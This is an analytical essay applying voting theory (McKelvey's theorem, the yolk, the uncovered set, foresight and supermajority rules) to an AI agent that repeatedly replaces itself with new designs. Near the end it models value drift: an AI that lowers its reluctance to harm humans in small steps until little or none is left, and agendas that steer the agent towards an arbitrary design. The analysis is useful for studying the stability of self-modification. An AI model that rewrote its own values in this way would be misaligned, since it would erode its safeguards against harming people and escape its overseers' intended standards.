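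Smaller gaps don't always have this effect. If the features come in steps of 0.1, the agent can still go from (0.3, 0.3) to (0.6, 0.6), then to (0.6, −0.5), (−0.5, −0.5) and (1.4, 1.4). Repeating the last three moves takes it outwards without limit, so, like the committee, it can reach any target on the grid. A fine grid can therefore let the agent move as freely as a continuous space would, provided that designs that far out exist, though for real programs many of them may not.

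### A standard that stays put

An agent that keeps rewriting itself can still meet the requirement of a fixed standard, because its design can change a great deal while it compares designs in the same way.

The agent could replace its planner, memory and search method but keep the part that makes the comparisons. Or the original agent could make every comparison itself, using blueprints. It would keep the winner of each comparison and build only the final winner. Somebody else could also set the tests and run them on every candidate.

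These arrangements can break down if the comparing part is itself open to replacement, because a candidate without it might win two of the three tests. Even if the part survives intact, its rankings may change, because it depends on the rest of the agent for information. For example, a successor that is better at predicting running costs may reverse the ranking of two designs, even though it values cheapness exactly as much as before. Such reversals should become rarer as the predictions improve, but a change in the criteria themselves could lead the agent to any design the new criteria favour.

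### Why a cycle is not enough

An agent's preferences can contain a cycle and still let it reach only a few designs. Suppose the agent that counts votes chooses among A, B and C, with the scores in the table, and a thousand other designs that all score less than 5 on everything. A, B and C each beat all of the thousand by three votes to none. If the agent starts at A, the order of the offers determines which of the three it ends with, but no order can take it to any of the thousand. If it starts at one of the thousand, it can enter the cycle but never leave it.

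More generally, suppose there are finitely many designs and every comparison has a winner. The designs fall into tiers. Every design in a higher tier beats every design in a lower one, and within a tier, a path leads from any design to any other. The agent can therefore move within its tier or up to a higher one, but never down. With a consistent ranking, each tier contains a single design. In the example, A, B and C form the top tier, however the others are arranged below them. An agent can reach every design from any start only if all the designs are in one tier.

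The experiments on people therefore leave the larger question open. A student who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has a tier of at least three options, but those choices don't show how many more it contains.

In McKelvey's setting, the tiers merge because of the geometry. Suppose the space contained a region in which every design beat every design outside it. Let b and c be two points on the region's boundary. Designs just inside the region near b beat designs just outside it near c. This holds however close the designs are to b and c, so a majority of the criteria must rank b at least as high as c. By the same reasoning, a majority must rank c at least as high as b. Any two majorities share a member, so at least one criterion must rank b and c equally.

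That would have to hold for every pair of points along the boundary. It does hold when one criterion settles every comparison and the boundary is a circle around that criterion's ideal point, as under Plott's symmetry. Otherwise it would require the kind of coincidence that McKelvey called extremely restrictive in his 1979 paper. With A, B, C and their thousand inferiors, no such coincidence is needed, because no designs in between connect the top tier to the rest.

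## How far would such a chain travel, and who sets the order?

McKelvey's theorem guarantees a replacement path to every design, but the path may be so long, or need such carefully chosen offers, that the agent would rarely follow it. The path's length depends on how close the criteria come to having an unbeaten design and on how much a design can change in one step. Whether the agent follows the path depends on how the offers are chosen.

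The distance limits below assume a fixed standard and an odd number of criteria. Each criterion has one vote, which goes to the design nearer to its ideal point.

### The longest possible step

The yolk is the smallest circle that meets every median line. Grofman and Feld (1992), in *Group Decision Making over Multidimensional Objects of Choice*, point out that when three ideal points form a triangle, any line that passes through one corner and crosses the triangle is a median line, since it leaves at most one point on each side. The smallest circle that meets all these lines is the triangle's inscribed circle, which touches all three sides.

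Suppose the agent replaces design x with design y. Let s be the distance between them, and let d and D be the distances of x and y from the yolk's centre, c. Now draw a line halfway between x and y, at right angles to the step. Criteria with ideal points on y's side of this halfway line vote for y. Since y wins, the median line parallel to the halfway line must lie on y's side of it. The yolk meets that median line, so c is within r of it. This means that c can lie on x's side of the halfway line, but only by some distance h that is no greater than r. Pythagoras gives D² − d² = 2sh, and therefore

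D² ≤ d² + 2rs.

Since s is at most d + D, the length of the route from x to y through c, this gives the same limit of 2r on a single replacement as Feld and Grofman's model. After k replacements, the agent can be at most 2kr further from the centre than it started. The path of four votes from (0.3, 0.3) to (1.67, 1.67) used about 1.94 of its limit of about 2.34.

A step gains the full 2r only if it passes through the centre and comes out on the far side. A fast outward path therefore has to swing back and forth across the space, and each swing is longer than the last. Feld and colleagues argue that moving a committee far from the centre usually takes either an impractically long agenda or one that swings wildly like this.

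An agenda too long for a committee may be practical for a program. Suppose the agent with ideal points at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) starts at (0.3, 0.3), and someone wants to move it 100 units from the centre. The limit implies at least 171 replacements, and repeating the last three moves of the four-vote path gets there in 217. If each comparison takes one second, this path takes less than four minutes. If the agent has to build and test each successor before comparing it, the same path could take years.

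The limit of 2kr also somewhat overstates how far k steps can go. Feld and colleagues note that when three ideal points form an equilateral triangle, going from the centre to a point just under 4r away takes at least three steps, although the general formula would allow two.

### Small modifications

Many agents could change only a little at a time, for example by editing one component and keeping the rest. If no step can be longer than m, the inequality becomes D² ≤ d² + 2rm. The squared distance can grow by at most 2rm per step, so the possible gain in distance shrinks as the distance grows. The figures below are some that Feld and colleagues calculated for a yolk of radius 1 and steps of at most 6. Without the limit on step length, the largest possible gain would be 2 at every distance.

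| Distance from the centre | Greatest distance after one more step | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.000 | 2.000 |
| 5 | 6.083 | 1.083 |
| 10 | 10.583 | 0.583 |
| 30 | 30.199 | 0.199 |

In this example, each step adds at most 12 to the squared distance. Going from distance 2 to distance 30 raises the squared distance from 4 to 900, so it takes at least 75 steps. Without the limit on step length, it could take as few as 14. Halving either the permitted step length or the yolk doubles the minimum number of steps.

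Adding up the inequality over a whole path shows that the total distance covered must be at least (D² − d²)/2r, whatever the size of the steps. In the example, the agent has to cover at least 448 units to end up 28 units further out, whether it takes 14 large steps or thousands of small ones.

Most of that distance is sideways movement. At 10r from the centre, an approved step can tilt outwards from sideways by at most about 6 degrees, and at 30r by at most about 2 degrees. Any step that points further outwards loses the vote, however short it is.

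If only two features can vary, an agent taking small steps might never reach distance 30. Feld and colleagues suspect that any limit on step length eventually blocks further outward movement in two dimensions. They didn't try to prove this, and they don't expect it to hold in higher dimensions. Their suspicion fits Schofield's finding that continuous majority-approved paths in two dimensions stay roughly within the area where no change would suit everybody.

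### The way back

Moving inwards is far easier. A design more than 2r from the yolk's centre loses directly to a design at the centre, and one more than 3r away loses to every design inside the yolk.

The agent can reach any design nearer to the centre than its current one in at most two steps. Feld and colleagues prove this by showing that if one design beats another and everything the other beats, it must be nearer to the centre. Suppose the current design is x and the target y is nearer to the centre. If y beats x, one step is enough. If it doesn't, y must beat some design z that x does not, so the agent can replace x with z, and then z with y.

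A limit on step length slows inward movement only by capping how far each step can go. With a yolk of radius 1 and steps of at most 6, the agent needs at least 75 steps to get from distance 2 to distance 30, but it can return in five by heading straight for the centre.

This makes it hard to lead the agent outwards. If step length is unlimited, an agent at distance 30 would accept any candidate within 28 of the centre, so a single moderate proposal from another source could undo all the earlier outward steps.

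### How many criteria?

These limits are tight only if the yolk is small compared with the distances that matter. Feld and colleagues expect that it is usually small compared with the spread of the ideal points, and that it probably shrinks as more voters join.

If an odd number n of ideal points lie evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, the yolk's radius is sin(180°/2n), which falls from 0.5 for three points to 0.17 for nine, 0.045 for 35 and 0.016 for 101. With 101 criteria, a single replacement could take the agent only about 0.03 further from the centre. For nine voters, Grofman and Feld give an agenda that starts at the centre and needs three intermediate options to move a modest distance outwards.

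An agent with only three or five criteria may therefore be in a worse position than a legislature. Adding criteria doesn't help much if they mostly repeat the existing ones. Suppose an agent has nine tests, but three are slightly different measures of speed, three of accuracy and three of running cost. Their ideal points form three tight clusters, and the yolk is about as large as it would be with three tests. For the yolk to shrink, the ideal points must be spread out so that any line through the middle divides them roughly evenly.

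### An adversary, chance or the agent's own search

An informed adversary who controls every offer is the most dangerous source of candidates, because they can use McKelvey's method to lead the agent to any target, limited only by the minimum number of steps needed to get there.

The process behaves quite differently when candidates arrive at random. Ferejohn, McKelvey and Packel (1984), in *Limiting Distributions for Continuous State Markov Voting Models*, studied a process in which chance picks each new option from among those that beat the current one. They proved that, when voters judge by distance, the process settles into a stable pattern in which the current option lies in each region of the space for a predictable share of the time. Under majority rule, if the voters come close to having an unbeaten point, the process spends most of its time near the centre. They describe the chaos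 in their abstract as "not probabilistically significant". McKelvey himself thus helped to show that a cycle through the whole space can matter very little in practice.

Small random changes show the reason most clearly. On almost any straight line through the current design, a small change wins in one direction and loses in the other. At a distance of 10r, every small change within about 84 degrees of straight inwards wins. In two dimensions, these directions make up 94% of all winning directions, so approved changes nearly always lead inwards.

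This guarantee weakens as the number of features grows, because most random directions in a space of many dimensions are almost at right angles to the inward direction. For a design with 100 features at the same distance of 10r, only about a third of winning directions are certain to lead inwards. So the inward pull on a complex program could be much weaker than it looks in two-dimensional diagrams.

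Brewer, Juybari and Moberly (2024), in *A comparison of zero- and minimal-intelligence agendas in majority-rule voting models*, calculated long-run patterns for three simple programs voting on a grid of 25,921 options, with each coordinate ranging from −80 to 80. The programs had ideal points at (−15, −9), (0, 17) and (15, −9). The triangle between these points takes up about 1.5% of the grid. From any option outside it, all three programs would agree on some improvement.

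The current option was inside the triangle 67% of the time when challengers were drawn at random from the whole grid, but 39% of the time when they were drawn only from the current option and those that could beat it. Under both procedures, the probability that a given point was the current option fell roughly exponentially with its distance from the centre.

Both procedures make the same replacements with the same relative frequencies, and differ only in how long each option stays in place. Few options can beat a central one, so it survives many challenges when challengers are drawn from the whole grid. It loses this advantage when candidates that would lose to it are screened out in advance. An agent whose search returned only winning candidates would therefore spend more of its time outside the triangle. It would rarely go far, but more often than not, some other design would be better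 on all three of its criteria.

Even the tendency towards the centre depends on how the criteria rank options. In another of Brewer and colleagues' examples, three programs divide 100 units among themselves, and each ranks divisions only by its own share. Random proposals spread the outcomes almost evenly over the 5,151 possible divisions. An agent that splits a fixed amount of computing power among three tasks could be in this position if the criterion for each task always favoured giving that task more. Ferejohn and colleagues' result about the centre doesn't cover this case, because these voters don't rank options by their distance from an ideal point. The smallest cycle, with designs A, B and C, has no centre either, and under random offers each design is in place a third of the time.

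Most self-modifying agents would presumably generate their own candidates. An agent that did so by making small random changes would tend to stay near the centre, at least if it had few features to vary. But its search might favour one criterion, such as speed, perhaps only because speed is easier to measure than accuracy. The search would then work like an agenda setter, even if nobody intended it to.

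Suppose the ideal points for speed, accuracy and running cost are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the agent is at (0.3, 0.3). A direct offer of (0, 0) fails because the current design is better on accuracy and running cost. If the agent is offered (0.24, 0) first, that design wins on speed and, very narrowly, on accuracy. Then (0, 0) beats (0.24, 0) on speed and running cost. After two steps the agent has the best possible design for speed, although speed counts for only one vote in three.

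The distance limits do not prevent this, since (0, 0) is only about 0.41 from the yolk's centre and a single step can move the agent up to 0.59 farther from the centre. Even if an agent never strays far, the order in which its search produces nearby designs can determine which one it chooses.

### Committees in the laboratory

Experiments with committees give some idea of what happens when the people voting also make the proposals. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (Plott and Levine, 1978) started from a decision at a large flying club to which Plott and Levine belonged. The club was about to choose a new fleet of aircraft by majority vote at a single meeting. Earlier meetings had cut hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, and the members held strong and conflicting opinions. Plott and Levine had preferences of their own and a chance to shape the agenda.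 They concluded that in some circumstances controlling the agenda alone seems to be enough to control a group's decision, though nobody yet knew the limits of those circumstances.

When nobody controls the agenda, outcomes are much more predictable. In the experiments reported in *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule* (Fiorina and Plott, 1978), groups of five people chose a point on a blackboard, and each member earned more the closer the result was to their own ideal point. Anyone could make a proposal, and voting continued until a majority agreed to stop. Committees that had an unbeaten point ended at it or close to it. In another series, a small shift in one member's ideal point left no unbeaten point, but the committees still ended surprisingly close to the same place.

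Fiorina and Plott compared their results with 16 theories and wondered whether the right theory was still undiscovered. The yolk offers a partial explanation of their results. A small departure from Plott's symmetry leaves the yolk small, so a short series of votes can't lead far from the centre.

Later researchers tested a more precise prediction, that committees choose from the *uncovered set*. An option belongs to this set if no other option beats both it and everything it beats. *The uncovered set and its applications* (Bianco, Kam and colleagues, 2017) describes a reanalysis of Fiorina and Plott's 15 committees without an unbeaten point. Twelve chose an option inside the uncovered set, and one more chose an option very close to its edge.

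Bianco, Lynch and colleagues (2008), in *The Constrained Instability of Majority Rule*, then ran their own experiments, with groups of five at computers and groups of 35 using pencil and paper. Voting began at a point that everybody wanted to leave, and any proposal was allowed. In one arrangement for five people, the uncovered set took up about 64% of the area in which no change would suit everybody, so ending inside it was weak evidence for the theory. Moving one member's ideal point reduced the figure to 18%, which made the test much stricter. Across the experiments, outcomes overwhelmingly fell in or near the uncovered set, and they moved with it when preferences changed. They weren't necessarily stable, though, because majorities could still replace one option in the set with another.

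Each of these committees made only one decision, whereas an agent might go on replacing itself indefinitely. Sauermann (2016), in *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule Revisited*, used two of Fiorina and Plott's arrangements but had each committee decide repeatedly while its members' preferences stayed the same. Over the course of the experiment, results moved away from the unbeaten point, which no majority would have left if members had voted only for their own payoffs.

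Fairness may be part of the explanation. In a later experiment, described in the University of Cologne's *New article in Journal of Experimental Political Science*, Sauermann kept the uncovered set in the same place and varied how fair the available outcomes were. He argues that predictions based on self-interest alone leave out people's concern for others. An agent's tests for speed and accuracy don't include that concern unless somebody builds it in, so human committees are an imperfect guide to where the agent would go.

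Who decides when to stop also matters. In the series with an unbeaten point, Fiorina and Plott found that 17 of 40 committees would have ended elsewhere if voting had stopped as soon as one proposal had defeated five others. Dougherty, Kisaalita and colleagues tested this directly in *Stopping rules for majority voting* (2018), with 245 people in groups of five. Some groups voted on when to stop, and some had 15 minutes. In the rest, a chair decided, and the chair was the member whose ideal point was furthest from the middle. A computer chose at random who could make each proposal, so the chairs had no special control over the offers. They still got results that suited them better, and their groups could go on voting for more than three times as many rounds. Holding out longer did not bring the outcome any closer to the chair's ideal point.

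The search that favoured speed also needs this power. If offers continue after the agent reaches (0, 0) and (0.3, 0.3) comes up again, it will win the accuracy and running-cost votes, and the agent will go back. Speed keeps its advantage only if the search stops at (0, 0) or never offers a design that would beat it.

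## Would foresight or a stricter rule confine the endpoints?

So far the agent has accepted every candidate that wins a majority against the current design. Without changing its criteria, it could instead look ahead to later offers, require more votes or a clearer gain, or change only one feature at a time. All of these rules limit where a replacement path can lead, but most also make the agent turn down real improvements.

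### Looking ahead

Among the agent's designs A, B and C, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The agent starts as A and knows that it will be offered C first and then B. If it considers only the current comparison at each step, it switches to C and then to B.

An agent with foresight reasons backwards from the last offer, B. It will accept B if it has become C by then, and refuse B if it is still A. Accepting C now therefore means ending at B, and refusing C means ending at A. Since A beats B, the agent refuses C.

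Political scientists call this *sophisticated voting*. The agent still compares two designs at a time and counts criteria, but it compares the endpoints its choices lead to.

The order of the offers still matters. If B is offered first and C second, keeping A leads to C, while an agent that accepts B stays there, because B beats C. The agent therefore accepts B, although A beats B in a direct comparison. The switch is better even by the speed criterion, which ranks A first, because it ranks C last. With foresight, the two agendas end at A and B, instead of B and C.

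Foresight makes a bigger difference on long paths. The agent whose criteria have ideal points at (0, 0) for speed, (1, 0) for accuracy and (0, 1) for running cost went from (0.3, 0.3) to (1.67, 1.67) in four votes. If it knows all four offers in advance, it refuses the first one, because accepting would eventually lead it to (0.69, −0.68), which is worse than the start on speed and running cost. It then also refuses the other three offers.

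### Why foresight limits the distance

Design A *covers* design B if A beats B and everything that B beats. Miller introduced this idea and the uncovered set in 1980. Shepsle and Weingast (1981) argued in *Uncovered Sets and Sophisticated Voting Outcomes with Implications for Agenda Institutions* that procedures for constructing an agenda constrain what majorities can choose. Feld and colleagues report that the 1984 version of the paper proved that voters who have foresight and know the agenda in advance never end at an option that the starting option covers.

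Shepsle and Weingast's method for finding the endpoint shows why. *Cycle avoiding trajectories, strategic agendas, and the duality of memory and foresight* (Miller, Grofman and Feld, 1990) explains the method. We list the starting design, followed by the offers in order, then work backward from the end of the list to build a shortlist. The last offer goes on the shortlist, and each earlier design joins only if it beats everything already there. The last design to join is the endpoint. For the list A, C, B, the shortlist begins with B. C doesn't join because it loses to B, and A joins because it beats B, so the agent ends at A.

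If the starting design doesn't make the shortlist, some design z on the shortlist beats it. The endpoint was the last to join, so it either is z or beats z. The endpoint is therefore at most two ordinary majority votes away from the start, however long the agenda is.

A single vote can take the agent at most 2r further from the centre of the yolk, whose radius is r. With foresight and a known agenda, the agent can therefore end at most 4r further out than it started, which is about 1.17 for the agent at (0.3, 0.3). Without foresight, there is no limit on how far out it can end.

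A limit of 4r still leaves a lot of room when there are only three criteria. Shepsle and Weingast's examples suggested that an agenda setter could usually still get an outcome at or near their own ideal point. Feld and colleagues reply that these examples had only three voters and that the limit would typically be tighter with more, but an agent with three criteria wouldn't benefit from that.

For example, a search that favours speed could lead the agent from (0.3, 0.3) to speed's ideal point, (0, 0), by offering (0.24, 0) and then (0, 0). An agent with foresight would refuse (0.24, 0), because it would foresee moving on to (0, 0), and it prefers the start to (0, 0). But if the search made the same offers in reverse order, the agent would foresee that after refusing (0, 0) it would accept (0.24, 0), which it likes less than (0, 0). So it would accept (0, 0) and stay there. Foresight protects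 this agent only against distant targets.

### When the agent doesn't know what comes next

All of this depends on voters knowing the agenda in advance. Feld and colleagues point out that when voters must decide on each proposal before the next one appears, they have no real alternative to voting sincerely.

A self-modifying agent is likely to be in that position. Its later offers will come from its successors, which may be better at inventing candidates than it is. To list every design they would think of, the agent would have to think of those designs itself.

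Suppose the agent is A and is offered C. It should accept if no other offer will follow, and refuse if B will follow. If the chance of B is one half, the speed criterion still favours refusing, since it ranks A first, and accuracy favours accepting, since it ranks A last. Running cost therefore decides. It ranks C first, A second and B third, so the answer depends on whether the possible gain from A to C outweighs the possible loss from A to B, which a ranking doesn't show.

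Foresight doesn't require a fixed list of offers. Vartiainen (2012), in *One-deviation principle and dynamic voting*, models farsighted voters who can keep replacing the current outcome until nobody challenges it. He proves that this process has a solution, which he finds by repeatedly applying a version of the uncovered set. In this solution, however, what the voters do next can depend on how they reached the current outcome as well as on the outcome itself.

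### Remembering instead

An agent can remember its earlier designs even if it can't foresee later offers. Miller and colleagues describe a committee that adopts a proposal only if it beats the current option and every previously adopted option. The argument for this rule is that a committee that has already improved on an earlier choice has no reason to accept something worse than that choice.

This is the shortlist method run forwards, so the agent can use it without knowing what comes next. Banks (1985), in *Sophisticated voting outcomes and agenda control*, identified exactly which options voters with foresight can end at. Miller and colleagues show that, across all possible orders, a committee with memory can end at the same options.

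From A, the agent with memory accepts C but then refuses B, because B loses to A. On the four-vote path, it accepts (0.69, 0.69) and refuses the other three offers. It can never return to a design it has left. Every design it adopts must beat the starting design directly, so it can never end more than 2r further from the centre than it started, which is half the limit under foresight.

The agent has to hold a separate vote between the candidate and each earlier design. If each criterion instead supported the candidate only when it ranked the candidate above all the earlier designs, the candidate could fail even though it would beat each of them by a majority in a separate vote.

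Memory doesn't remove the influence of the starting point. If all three designs keep coming up, an agent that starts at A ends at C, one that starts at B ends at A, and one that starts at C ends at B. The rule also works only if each successor inherits the list and applies it. A successor that won its vote but dropped the list could start wandering again.

A simpler option for an agent that works from blueprints is to make its comparisons in the usual way and then, before building anything, compare the final winner with its original design. This also limits the endpoint to 2r beyond the starting distance, but if the winner fails the last comparison, the agent is left with the original design.

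### Requiring more votes

The agent could also require more than a bare majority. Greenberg (1979), in *Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives*, proved how many votes it takes to guarantee an unbeaten option. With n voters and m dimensions, the required number of votes must be greater than

n × m/(m + 1).

Under any lower requirement, some set of preferences lets every option be beaten by another. The theorem assumes that the options fill a bounded region without gaps or dents, and that preferences are continuous and convex. Convexity means roughly that a voter who prefers two options to a third also prefers everything between those two to the third.

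For three criteria and two features, the formula gives 2, so the guarantee requires all three votes. Two votes were not enough in the earlier example with the triangle of ideal points.

The same problem appears in more dimensions. Suppose four criteria have ideal points at the corners of a triangular pyramid. No design can lie on all four faces at once, and moving a design perpendicularly onto a face it isn't on brings it closer to all three corners of that face. Some replacement is therefore always better on three of the four criteria, so only a rule requiring improvement on all four can stop the replacements.

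With nine criteria, the guarantee requires five votes if one feature can vary, seven if two or three can, eight if four to seven can, and all nine if eight or more can. In general, it requires unanimity once the number of features is at least one less than the number of criteria. Most programs have far more features than that. Greenberg derived a similar condition for a finite list of options, under which only unanimity is sure to work once there are at least as many options as voters.

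An unbeaten design is a possible stopping place for the path, and when criteria rank designs by distance from their ideal points, every approved replacement also brings the agent nearer to it. Suppose c is unbeaten and the agent replaces x with y. Every criterion that favors y has its ideal point on y's side of the line halfway between x and y. If c were not on that side too, moving it slightly in the direction from x to y would bring it nearer to all those ideal points. The same criteria would then approve replacing c, which contradicts c being unbeaten. Therefore c must be nearer to y than to x, and the agent can never cycle or end up further from c than it started.

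Greenberg's condition covers the worst possible arrangement of preferences, and many arrangements need fewer votes. In Miller's example with 435 voters in two dimensions, an unbeaten point exists when a change requires only 230 votes, although guaranteeing one for every arrangement would require 291. An agent with many well-spread criteria might therefore need little more than a simple majority, but an agent with three criteria has no threshold available between two votes and all three.

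A unanimity rule can block very large improvements. Suppose the current design scores 27 for speed, 5 for accuracy and 15 for running cost, and a candidate scores 26, 25 and 25. The agent would refuse the candidate because it scores one point lower on speed. If each of nine criteria independently favoured half of all proposed changes, a majority would favour one change in two, but all nine would favour only one in 512.

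With ideal points at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the agent could never leave (0.3, 0.3) under unanimity, because every design in the triangle is unbeaten. The order of offers still matters if the agent starts outside the triangle. An agent at (0.8, 0.8) would accept any of (0.4, 0.4), (0.55, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.55), and whichever was offered first would be final.

### Requiring a clear gain

McKelvey's paths depend on criteria that count even tiny improvements. Feld and Grofman (1991), in *Incumbency Advantage, Voter Loyalty and the Benefit of the Doubt*, found that if all voters slightly favour the incumbent, the incumbent may become impossible to defeat. An agent could favour its current design in the same way, by counting a criterion's vote for a new design only if that design is nearer to the criterion's ideal point than the current design is, by more than some margin g.

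With a margin of 0.1, no step could move the agent from (0.3, 0.3). That design is about 0.42 from speed's ideal point and 0.76 from accuracy's, a total of 1.19. The two ideal points are 1 apart, so any candidate's distances from them must add up to at least 1. A step can therefore reduce the total by at most 0.19, but reducing both distances by more than 0.1 would reduce it by more than 0.2. The same calculation rules out the other two pairs.

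The same margin would not contain an agent that was already far out. From (1.67, 1.67), the agent could still go to (1.67, −1.52), then (−1.47, −1.52), then (2.44, 2.39), with two criteria gaining more than 0.1 at each step.

A larger margin stops the agent from any start. If a criterion gains more than g from a step, its ideal point lies more than g/2 beyond the halfway line between the old design and the new one. For a step of length s that takes the agent from distance d to distance D, this tightens the earlier limit of D² ≤ d² + 2rs to

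D² ≤ d² + s(2r − g).

If g is greater than 2r, every replacement brings the agent nearer to the centre. Each step must also be longer than g, because a step's gain on any criterion can't exceed its length. The squared distance to the centre therefore falls by at least g(g − 2r) each time, so the path must end after a limited number of steps.

For this agent, the margin 2r is about 0.59, which is very demanding. At (0.3, 0.3), no replacement could meet it on the speed criterion, because that criterion's ideal point is only 0.42 away. A margin would also seriously handicap an agent that improves through many small changes. It might refuse a hundred of them one by one, even though it would accept all hundred as a package.

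*Stability Induced by "No-Quibbling"* (Feld and Grofman, 1996) studies a similar rule, under which voters ignore proposals too close to the current option. If the minimum distance is greater than 2r, no permitted proposal can lead out of a certain zone around the centre.

Requiring each step to cover a minimum distance is a weaker safeguard than requiring a clear gain, because a long step can bring a tiny gain. A minimum distance of 1 would keep the agent at (0.3, 0.3), but an agent at (0.69, 0.69) could follow the rest of the four-vote path, because those steps are about 1.37, 1.37 and 3.32 long.

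Feld and Grofman therefore also consider a rule against skipping, under which voters reject a proposal if some option on the straight line between it and the current option beats both. This rule would block all four steps of the path. Each step jumps across a median line to a point near its starting point's mirror image, and the point where the step crosses that line beats both ends. Combined with a minimum distance of at least 2r, the rule prevents any outward movement.

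### One feature at a time

The last way to confine the agent is to restrict what an offer may change. *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models* (Shepsle, 1979) studied committees that vote on one dimension at a time. Each vote works like the one-dimensional case, where the median wins. Shepsle called the result a *structure-induced equilibrium*, because the stability comes partly from the rules.

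Suppose the two features are memory and checking time, and each offer may change only one of them. The three criteria prefer memory values of 0, 1 and 0, and checking times of 0, 0 and 1, so both medians are 0. If offers keep coming and include the median values, the agent settles at (0, 0) wherever it starts. Neither feature can move further from its median along the way.

The order of the features also makes no difference, because under each criterion the preferred amount of memory is the same whatever the checking time. If it depended on the checking time, the order could matter again.

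However, the endpoint depends on how the programmer divides the design into features. The same designs could be described by total resource use (memory plus checking time) and balance (memory minus checking time), which amounts to turning the axes by 45 degrees. The criteria's ideal values for total use are 0, 1 and 1, so the median is 1. Their ideal values for balance are 0, 1 and −1, so the median is 0. The agent therefore settles where memory and checking time are equal and add up to 1, at (0.5, 0.5).

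Both descriptions are reasonable, and they share the same criteria and available designs, but the first leads to the best possible design for speed and the second to a compromise between accuracy and running cost. In a direct comparison, (0.5, 0.5) beats (0, 0). An agent that only changed one of the original features at a time would never make that comparison, so it might not discover that it had stopped at a design that loses to others.

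Feld and Grofman (1988), in *Majority rule outcomes and the structure of debate*, use academic hiring to illustrate the problem. A department might first decide whether to hire a junior or a senior person and then choose between a theorist and an empiricist. Or it might first decide on the candidate's political leaning and then on the scope of their research. If these two pairs of dimensions describe the same candidates from different angles, the choice of pair can change who is hired. Feld and Grofman suspect that some of the procedural haggling in faculty meetings comes from a dim awareness of this.

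They also proved that with m dimensions at right angles to each other, however those dimensions are chosen, every possible endpoint lies within √m × r of the yolk's centre. For the agent with two features, this limit is about 0.41, and (0, 0) is exactly that far from the centre. The limit grows with the number of features, to 4r with 16 features and 10r with 100.

A self-modifying agent might change how it is divided into features. If it reorganised its code so that one setting controlled total resources and another controlled the balance, it could leave (0, 0) for (0.5, 0.5) by changing a single setting. The rule guarantees a stable endpoint only while that division stays fixed.

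Letting the criteria vote on the division would bring back the original problem. Feld and Grofman note that with three voters, the possible endpoints themselves form cycles. For this agent, turning the axes by about 8 degrees leads to (0.14, 0.02), by 45 degrees to (0.5, 0.5), and by about 63 degrees to (0.2, 0.4). By two votes to one, (0.5, 0.5) beats (0.14, 0.02), which beats (0.2, 0.4), which beats (0.5, 0.5).

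## What changes when each successor judges by its own values?

Foresight, stricter voting rules and limits on what an offer may change all restrict where an agent can end up if its criteria stay the same. If each successor judges by its own values instead, the agent can drift far even though no design on its path has cyclic preferences.

### The approval graph

In an *approval graph*, each design is a point, and an arrow runs from x to y whenever x, judging by its own values, approves y as its replacement. A replacement path follows the arrows, and the reachable set from a given start contains every design the arrows lead to.

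Under a fixed standard, the same values determine every arrow, so an arrow from x to y rules out an arrow from y to x. When each design judges by its own values, x's values determine the arrows that leave x, and y's values determine those that leave y. Two designs can therefore approve each other. For example, a cautious design might prefer to be bold while the bold design would prefer to be cautious, and neither would be inconsistent.

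Any pattern of arrows is possible. For any graph, we can give each design a ranking that places the designs its arrows point to above itself and all the others below. Each ranking is consistent, and together they produce exactly the arrows in the graph. So we can't learn anything about where a path through the designs leads by checking each design's ranking for consistency.

McKelvey's paths need at least three criteria that disagree along at least two dimensions. But an agent whose standard changes with each successor can drift along a single dimension, even if it has only one utility function at each stage.

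### Gandhi and the pills

The best-known example comes from Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*. Gandhi would refuse $1 million to take a pill that turned him into a murderer, because he doesn't want people to die. Then someone offers him $1 million to take a pill that makes him 1% less reluctant to murder. He would still be very unlikely to kill anyone, and he could give the money to charity and perhaps save some lives. He accepts, and then he gets the same offer again.

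The original Gandhi might be willing to take only five pills. But the Gandhi who decides about the sixth has 95% of the original's reluctance to kill, and is slightly less worried about losing the rest. If every successive Gandhi is comfortable becoming 5% more murderous, each will take another five pills, until he is killing everyone he sees.

*Schelling Shifts During AI Self-Modification* (2018) applies the story to an AI that lowers its reluctance to hurt humans so it can make decisions faster. The AI is confident that a version with 95% of its reluctance would never hurt anyone, so it makes the change. Its successor reasons the same way and lowers its own reluctance by another 5%, to 90.25% of the original level. At that rate, reluctance falls below half its original level after 14 rounds.

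### A model of the pills

In both stories, every version is willing to go further. A small model shows when that would be so. Let each pill pay 1, meaning $1 million, and remove one hundredth of the original reluctance. A Gandhi who has already lost a share s of his reluctance values a total loss of t at

100t − K(1 − s)t².

The first part is the money, and the second is the harm as he currently sees it. The harm grows with the square of t, so the first few pills do almost none. The factor (1 − s) reduces the weight he gives to harm as his reluctance fades, and K is the weight the original Gandhi gives it. Each Gandhi ranks all the possible outcomes consistently, and his ranking has a single peak.

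The original's favourite outcome is t = 50/K, which is about 24% for K = 210 and 26% for K = 190. With fixed values, he would stop there even if he took the pills one at a time. The table shows what happens when each pill changes the values used to judge the next one.

| | K = 210 | K = 190 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of reluctance the original likes best | 24% | 26% |
| Loss at which the chain of single pills stops | 38% | 100% |
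| Original's value for his favourite outcome | 11.9 | 13.2 |
| Original's value for the actual endpoint | 7.7 | −90.0 |

With K = 210, the drift is mild. The original would have liked to stop earlier, but he still prefers the endpoint to taking no pills. With K = 190, he cares only about 10% less, yet the chain runs until he has no reluctance left. From the 53rd pill onwards, the outcome is worse by his original values than if he had taken none.

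The difference arises because each further pill does more harm, but Gandhi also cares less about harm as he takes more. For small pills, he values the harm from the next one at about 0.02 × K × s(1 − s). This peaks at K/200, when half of his reluctance is gone. Each pill pays 1, so Gandhi stops before the halfway mark if K is above 200, but the harm never outweighs the payment if K is below 200.

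With pills of exactly 1%, the threshold is about 198. For K = 190, the loss from the next pill is 0.02 at the start, 0.73 after 25 pills, 0.96 after 50 and 0.72 after 75. Once Gandhi gets past halfway, he therefore finds each remaining pill easier to accept. In this model, the chain either stops in the first half or runs to the end.

Small changes in the offers can matter as much as small changes in K. If each pill paid $950,000 instead of $1 million, the chain for K = 190 would stop at 45%. An agent close to the threshold could look safe in a test and then lose the value altogether if the rewards for changing it rose slightly.

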